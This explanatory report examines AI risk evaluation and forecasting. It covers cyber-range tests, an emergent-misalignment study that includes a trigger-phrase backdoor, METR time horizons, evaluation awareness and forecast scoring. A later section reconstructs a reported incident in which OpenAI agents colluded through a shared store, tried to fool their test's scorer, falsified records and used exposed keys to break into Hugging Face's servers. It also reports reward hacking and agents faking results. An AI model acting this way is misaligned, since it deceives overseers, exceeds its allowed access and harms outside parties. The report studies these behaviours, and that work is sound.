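Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats to these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI system was watching the network and responding to the attack. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI said to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human helper could make the models more effective.

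The test probably understates what the models could do in that network, but it provides little evidence about an actively defended network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test was not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

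The early warning mostly gives companies time to prepare. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind the leading ones. He therefore expects openly available models to have similar abilities during 2027. If the gap stays about the same, companies have an approximate deadline for replacing old machines and practising how to recover from an attack.

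### What if researchers build the flaw themselves?

A capability evaluation shows what a model can do, but not why it might do something its developer never wanted. When an ordinary model misbehaves, the cause is hard to find because the model was trained on an enormous amount of text and adjusted many times. Researchers can get around this by deliberately giving a model a known flaw, much as medical researchers give mice a disease, and then changing one thing at a time.

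In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

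When the researchers trained the model on secure code instead, the problem almost never appeared. It also almost never appeared when the code had the same kind of security flaws but the user had asked for them, for example to teach a class on computer security. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the wider change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was apparently harming someone who trusted it.

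Knowing the cause also makes it possible to test remedies. Researchers at OpenAI later found that they could largely restore a model with this problem by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. They could not have measured the recovery as cleanly without knowing what caused the problem.

This suggests that a narrow flaw in training can spread to unrelated behaviour. A company that customises a model to write code should therefore also check its answers on other subjects. But the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary development, because companies don't usually train a model on thousands of examples of treachery. The 20% figure also comes from eight questions that the researchers selected, so it isn't the share of all conversations that would go wrong. And a model that says AI should enslave people is still far from being able to do so.

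The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. Its answers to other questions looked normal unless the questions also contained the phrase. Someone testing this model without knowing the phrase would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

### Does the model help people in practice?

A model can do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge and still be of little help to someone doing laboratory work. This matters for assessing the risk of biological weapons, because leading models already outperform experts on some of these tests. A controlled trial can measure directly how much a model helps, by giving it to some people and not to others.

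In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

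Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that the models made people worse at the tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the true effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

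The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be harder than anyone expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. Subject experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the low rates that occurred, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A failure to find an effect is therefore poor evidence that none exists.

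Other measurements suggest that the models helped somewhat. In growing cells, the easiest of the three core tasks, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked in the later tasks, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that a model made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is better to treat the result as a reason to run a larger trial than as a finding.

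The trial also suggests some reasons why strong written scores did not lead to finished work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

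The trial supports the conclusion that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this kind of laboratory work. It does not prove that a language model is safe, because a determined person could spend longer than eight weeks or already have some training. The trial also made some things easier than they would be in reality, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the steps separately. Its results would therefore be a poor estimate of how many people could make a dangerous virus.

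The results apply even less well to later models. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and more capable models have followed. Better models and specialised tools could also correct mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session, which is quick for a trial of this kind but slow compared with the pace of AI development. Researchers could repeat the trial with every new generation of models, but by the time they finished, people would usually be using the next one.

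### How far ahead can researchers extend a trend?

Researchers make predictions about future AI models by measuring a series of older ones and extending the trend. The best-known example comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks on which the model succeeds half the time.

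METR finds the horizon by timing people with the right expertise on many tasks, mostly in software, and having the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon is therefore expected to fail about half of the tasks that take these people 12 hours. It doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours itself, and it can't necessarily do every job a person does in that time. AISI uses an 80% success rate for its own cybersecurity horizons, which makes them shorter because the model has to be more reliable.

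If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant pace, its future value is

*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *H* is the present horizon, *t* is how far ahead one looks and *d* is the doubling time. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days from models released since 2024. A doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, is close to what METR found in 2025 for the whole period since 2019. The two give very different futures:

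| Time ahead | Horizon if it doubles every 89 days | Horizon if it doubles every 207 days |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 50 hours | 22 hours |
| One year | 206 hours | 41 hours |
| Two years | about 3,500 hours | 138 hours |

After one year, the faster trend leads to tasks that take a person about five working weeks, and the slower one to tasks that take one week. After two years, the faster trend leads to tasks that take nearly two working years, and the slower one to tasks that take less than a month. The gap grows from a factor of 5 to about 26 because the doubling time is in the exponent, so any error in it compounds.

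No statistical rule settles which period to use. A long period includes more models, so one unusual model has less influence, but it also includes training methods that companies have since abandoned. A recent period reflects how companies build models now, but it includes fewer of them. If the recent pace came from companies rapidly expanding a new training method, the pace could slow when they can't expand that method much further. Anyone who picks 89 days is therefore assuming that the cause of the recent pace will continue, which the data can't confirm.

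AISI's estimates show how quickly projections can change. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could do was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Starting from 12-hour tasks, the revision would about double the one-year projection, from 34 hours to 70. Leaving out any single model would have kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

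Errors in the estimates of how long people take to do tasks affect the length of AI time horizons more than how fast they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in these human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a large systematic error. With a doubling time of 89 days, an error of that size would move the date of any milestone by about 107 days. That is a sizeable shift, but over a year or two it matters less than the choice between doubling times of 89 and 207 days.

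Doublings of the time horizon may not all reflect the same improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A fairly small improvement can therefore raise a system's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger improvement. A trend that includes the years when systems moved through the 2-to-30-minute range may overstate how fast AI improved in those years.

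The trend in AI progress could also change, because AI systems now help to build their successors. In November 2026 METR reported on how much this was happening at Anthropic. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If this continues, even the 89-day line might be too slow. But the range is wide, and Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of what might hold progress back, so outsiders can't check the most important assumption.

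### What happens when the tests become too easy?

A test can't distinguish between two models that both pass everything. In the set of tasks that AISI uses to estimate cybersecurity horizons, only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without some failures, the tasks can't show the limit of a model's ability, so horizon estimates for models this strong become extremely uncertain.

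METR is also finding AI capabilities harder to measure. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. For one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single trend line can hide these weaknesses, because most of the tasks behind it have answers that a computer can check.

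Researchers can build harder tests, but that takes time. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Tests like this give early warning only if researchers build harder ones before models can solve them, which they sometimes failed to do in 2026.

### Did the testers ask in the right way?

A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. To keep old and new models comparable, AISI limits each task in its horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. This limit understates what the new models can do. GPT-5.5 did not always solve one of the six longest tasks under the limit, but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. On the cyber ranges, AISI allowed 100 million tokens and still found that more would probably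 have helped.

For this reason, a failed test shows only that the model failed with the amount of effort the tester put in, and somebody who wants to misuse the model may put in more. To rule out an ability, a tester has to try about as hard as the most determined user would. That is expensive, and the effort needed is difficult to judge because users keep discovering new methods after a model's release. The biology trial had a similar problem with its participants. Four hours of training taught them the basics of using a language model, but 40% of those who had one never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong.

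### Does the model know that it is a test?

A model could behave better when it recognises a test, as people drive more carefully when they see a police car. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell. They collected 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given one item from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test item as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the people in the study scored 92%.

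Those figures are from 2025, and the problem has probably grown since. The same blogger, thezvi, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of recognising tests in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He thinks it is now safe to assume that future versions will always recognise tests. That goes beyond the evidence, since a model can mention that it might be in a test without being sure, and without changing what it does.

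When a model recognises that it is being tested, some kinds of result are affected more than others. A model can't fake a successful attack on a simulated network, so AISI's positive findings stand even if the model knew that the network was not real. A failed attack is less convincing evidence, because the model might have held back. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are affected most. A model that refuses to deceive a user may have been well trained, or it may have noticed that it was being tested. These tests can also overstate the danger, when a model does something alarming because it takes the situation for a game and would have been more careful with real people.

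Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary work or by studying how models behave in real use, but neither solves it completely. Even a realistic test of whether a model would help start an epidemic must avoid any chance of starting one, and a capable model may notice the precautions.

### How far is an ability from a harm?

Even a perfect measure of ability would leave out much of what determines whether harm occurs. An attacker needs access to a suitable model, a way past its safeguards and a reason to use it, and the victim may have good defences. METR likewise said in its summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that capabilities were increasing very rapidly in some sense, but that it was unclear how this corresponded to real-world impact.

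Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers and so greatly exaggerate what AI can do in messy, real work. Data from OpenAI give him some support. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On this evidence, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's real research (the task length at which its agents succeed half the time) is below four hours, much shorter than benchmark results suggest.

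The same data show rapid improvement, though. In March 2026 the two figures were 23% and 13%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models got better. The figures understate the progress if staff started giving agents harder tasks, and exaggerate it if staff learned to avoid the tasks that agents fail.

Naam's argument is also stronger for some harms than for others. A success rate of 46% is a nuisance for a researcher, who has to check every result and redo more than half the work. It is a serious obstacle to gradual disempowerment, because firms won't hand over decisions to a system that gets most of them wrong. But a criminal can throw away the failures. If independent attempts to break into a network each had a 10% chance of working, 22 of them would have a 90% chance of at least one success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost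 $168, so 22 attempts might cost less than $4,000.

Whether this would work outside a laboratory depends largely on the defenders, who could notice the first failed attempt and block the next 21. AISI has not yet measured the effect of defenders on its ranges. On The Last Ones, a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm, and on Zero Energy nobody was there to respond to one.

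## How accurate have predictions of AI harm been?

Some predictions from surveys, scenarios and tests are now old enough to check. Checking them fairly is difficult because many warnings came without a date or a probability, and because it is easy to pick out the warnings that came true and forget the rest.

### How do people score a forecast?

A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance:

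- If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than that would have done better by doing so.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but says *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). They can change only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

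A probability of human extinction is almost impossible to score this way. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and another at 0.38%. If humanity survives, their scores are 0.0009 and 0.00001, a trivial difference. If it doesn't, nobody will be there to work out the scores. The lower estimate therefore gets the better score in the only case where anyone can compare them, whether or not it was more sensible. There is also only one outcome to check. With 100 independent dangers of the same kind, the two estimates would be easier to tell apart, because the first implies a 95% chance of at least one disaster and the second a 32% chance.

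Forecasters could instead earn trust by doing well on questions about the next few years. This helps only if the same skill works for predicting human extinction. Someone predicting next year's AI test scores can extend a trend from earlier years, but human extinction has no past cases to learn from.

### What did the experts and superforecasters get wrong?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on this subject so far. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, often on subjects outside their own work. The tournament had four stages and rewarded participants both for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

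The experts and superforecasters had moved very little towards each other by the end. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference website, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI. The table shows how likely each group had thought the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

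| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

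On the Olympiad question, these probabilities would give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

The experts' greater accuracy on these questions is weak evidence that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. The comparison covers only four questions, none of them about harm, and the answers are closely related, because one unexpected improvement in language models could raise all four results. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have been closer on AI partly because they expected more progress in general.

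The institute also found that correlations between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about long-term risks were close to zero, so short-term accuracy gives little help in choosing between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

Individual forecasters beat neither a simple rule that nothing would change nor one that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. These rules do well when most questions concern slow changes or unlikely events that don't happen. The no-change rule would also be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened.

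The next group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute now also runs a panel that answers questions about AI repeatedly, so people can see forecasts change between tournaments. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters were no longer the more sceptical group on this question, although nobody can score either forecast yet.

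### How closely has the world followed AI 2027?

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario with many dates and numbers, which makes it easier to check than most warnings. It describes AI systems taking over the work of AI research during 2027 and soon becoming far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later, so AGI arriving in 2029 would not prove them badly wrong.

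Two of them graded the predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. If the scenario expects something after six months and it takes eight, the pace is 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. The main results were mixed:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
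- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reached that value in June.
- The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real lead was at most about two months.

The grade depends on the method of averaging. The 65% comes from averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power. The graders explain why they prefer the lower figure, but any grade they give is less convincing because they are assessing their own predictions.

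The scenario also predicted that in late 2025, chatbots in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The graders mentioned a possible counterexample from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They were unsure whether to count it, because users had partly provoked it.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They admitted that the scenario had been wrong about China, because as far as they knew the government had not merged the country's AI projects. Their largest numerical error was in predicting that AI would matter more to the public, as the survey they had chosen showed no rise.

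On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their estimates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

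This is weaker support for the scenario than it appears. METR's estimate has a wide range, and if AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration across that range, its contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November below 4%. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model was badly wrong, and neither possibility justifies much confidence in the new dates.

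Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimates how long a task AI can complete in real research, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. Both sides could be partly right. An AI system that does hundreds of short tasks well can speed up a laboratory even if it can't carry out a long project alone. But to replace the researchers, it would have to complete long projects too, so Naam's data are a good reason to doubt the 2027 date.

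Most of these grades measure how fast AI is improving or how much money it makes. They are little evidence of whether powerful AI would turn against people, which is the most frightening part of the scenario and comes too late in it to check yet.

### Four older warnings

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published in February 2018, covered roughly the next five years. It predicted that AI would make personalised phishing cheaper, help attackers exploit flaws in software, and produce convincing fake recordings. All of these have since happened, but hacking took longer than five years to become as serious as the report warned. No AI model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network until April 2026. The report also included a hypothetical scenario in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a finance ministry and kills the minister,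 but nobody has reported an attack like that. The report was right about the general direction, but it covered so many dangers, mostly without probabilities, that some were likely to come true.

OpenAI's fears about its language model GPT-2 were more specific. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version because it worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No widespread harm from GPT-2 followed. The company was right that machine-written text could deceive people, but it overestimated the harm GPT-2 would do, since the model often lost track of what it was writing about.

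The fear that fakes would wreck the elections of 2024 also turned out to be exaggerated. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar writes that it was premature to predict that artificial content would destroy democratic institutions on its own. People did try to use it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, counted only 16 AI fakes that spread widely during that year's British general election and found no evidence that they meaningfully affected the result. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, quoted on the blog Second Thoughts, acknowledged that "AI propaganda hasn’t been as effective as feared".

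One likely reason is that political liars already had easy methods, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph. If so, AI adds less danger than the number of fakes would suggest. Small effects are also hard to detect, so it is easier to rule out a disaster than to show that no fake ever changed a vote.

The most accurate of these warnings is from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. They imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess and so disables its own vision. They expected this kind of failure, known as reward hacking, to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex, and it has since become a familiar problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted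 against their users' intentions, some by faking results and trying to hide what they had done.

The prediction included a mechanism, which makes it more impressive than a general warning that AI might misbehave. But researchers already knew of small examples in 2016, so they were partly extending a pattern. METR's count of 44 incidents also doesn't show how often agents cheat, because it doesn't include the number of tasks that went normally.

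### What happened in the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been giving tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret string of characters as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way.

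OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did instead:

1. On 8 July, agents looking for ways to cheat discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this as a message board.
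2. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating.
3. They divided up the work of finding a way to fool the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.
4. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys that somebody had left exposed online. The agents hoped that records stored there would show how the scorer worked. About 700 of them joined the attack, which reached the company's servers the next day.

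OpenAI first said its agents had been trying to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues (two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. This fits the order of events, since the agents could already produce the flags. The agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help with cheating and because they tended to help other agents.

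This strongly supports the 2016 prediction. The agents pursued a passing score in ways the designers had not intended, and more capable agents could go further in doing so. Their behavior also gives some support to the instrumental convergence thesis, because they gained access to other computers as a means to an unrelated goal.

The incident does not show that AI agents want power for its own sake or intend to harm people. When agents explained why they wanted to falsify their records, they were trying to trick the automated scorer rather than a person. The incident also does not show agents resisting shutdown. The attack faded on 12 July, after the runs of all its identified coordinators had ended and the stolen access had produced little of use. Many agents had volunteered to ruin their own chances, which is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of a machine that protects itself to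 reach its goal.

Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned the hopeful possibility that several misaligned systems might keep one another in check. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents in the incident were copies of one research model, and an OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Copies of a single model now look like a poor safeguard against one another, though systems from rival companies might behave differently.

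Commentators drew much broader conclusions. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) called the events "exactly what has been predicted" on several levels. That is fair for the predictions about cheating and about agents using whatever access they can find, but too generous if it includes the prediction that AI will destroy humanity. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She knows the case better than almost anyone, but nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. The agents still ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and a takeover would require agents to succeed while people were trying hard to stop them.

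The investigation has unusual weaknesses. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found it unreliable and could not rule out that it had deceived them. They had no access to the research model behind most of the activity, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. The evidence is therefore stronger for the number of messages and the course of the attack than for the agents' motives.

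### When does a warning prevent the harm?

A prediction can turn out to be wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI agents will attack another company next year. If AI companies respond by pausing training and improving their security, and no attack follows, the forecast will look wrong and receive a poor Brier score of 0.49. The pauses after the incidents of 2026 may make current warnings look wrong in the same way.

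Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by stating their assumptions. The experts in the Delphi study, for instance, gave one estimate assuming no new measures and another assuming some. But people can check only the estimate whose assumption turns out to be true. When a predicted harm doesn't happen, the forecaster can also claim that the warning prevented it, and that claim needs separate evidence.

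GPT-2 is a useful case because the precaution, a staged release, ended in November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. If the staged release had been all that prevented a flood of fake news, the flood should have started after that. It didn't, so the fear was probably exaggerated. The delay might still have given people time to prepare, but there is little sign that they needed it.

One comparison also gives some support to Lazar's claim that early warnings reduced discrimination by algorithms. If he is right, companies that researchers had publicly criticised should have improved more than others. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that three companies' programs for identifying a person's gender from a photograph were wrong for 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing*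 (2019), those companies' error rates had fallen to 17% or less. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not examined, had error rates of 31% and 23%.

This is evidence that published research can make companies fix particular products. However, nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's products the first time, so they might have been improving too. The evidence also doesn't show how much discrimination the research prevented overall.

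### Can warnings make AI more dangerous?

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including stories about evil robots and research on how AI might deceive people. Some researchers worry that a model could learn from this text that AI systems behave deceptively, in which case warnings about deception would help cause it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four fairly small language models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

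They then gave each model 4,174 situations with a choice between two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from material about AI safety, including a passage from *AI 2027*. The artificial documents covered situations from the questions based on articles, but not those based on textbooks. This made it possible to check whether any effect spread to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

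| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about misbehaviour raised the rate of misaligned actions by six percentage points in the situations the documents described and had no effect in others. The researchers then trained all four models further to be helpful assistants. Afterwards, the model that had read the documents about misbehaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. One possible reason is that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clearer idea of it. However, Tice and colleagues also found that adding such documents in other ways did leave a lasting increase in misaligned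 actions.

The filtered model's results are more concerning, since removing discussion of AI lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points. But the filter removed about 9% of the training text, including science fiction and ordinary articles about AI, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from serious warnings. The models also only picked between two answers, so the experiment did not test whether a model that chose "avoid the shutdown" would act that way.

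None of this is a good reason for researchers to stop publishing, because companies choose what their models learn from. Adding examples of good behaviour worked far better than removing discussion of AI. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with these examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time after further training, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

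While working, agents can also react to what people write. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents read the research paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check their records for cheating. They spent much of the following days learning how to falsify those records.

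## How are foreseen harms turned into precautions?

To take precautions against an AI model breaking into a hospital's computers, for example, someone has to decide what would show that the danger is close and what to do about it. AI companies mostly do this through threshold commitments, which are promises to apply specified safeguards if a system reaches a specified level of danger. They publish these promises in documents called frontier safety frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, many frameworks include a timetable for tests, conditions for halting development and arrangements for holding the company to its policy.

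A company can handle the evidence dilemma in one way by committing in advance to what it will do if a model reaches a capability threshold. It avoids paying for expensive safeguards while its models are too weak to need them, and it decides what to do before a finished product makes it harder to stop. But a promise about a future model is easy to make, so its value depends on what the company does when a model reaches the threshold.

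### From a threat model to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with threat models. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability that would make the harm possible. The harm must be one that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Some other dangers, such as an agent that copies itself and resists shutdown, are on a second list for further study.

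These criteria suit sudden disasters but would be hard to apply to gradual disempowerment, because no test of a single model can measure how much firms and governments have come to depend on AI.

OpenAI then sets two thresholds for each area. For cyberattacks they are roughly as follows, where a zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
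| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
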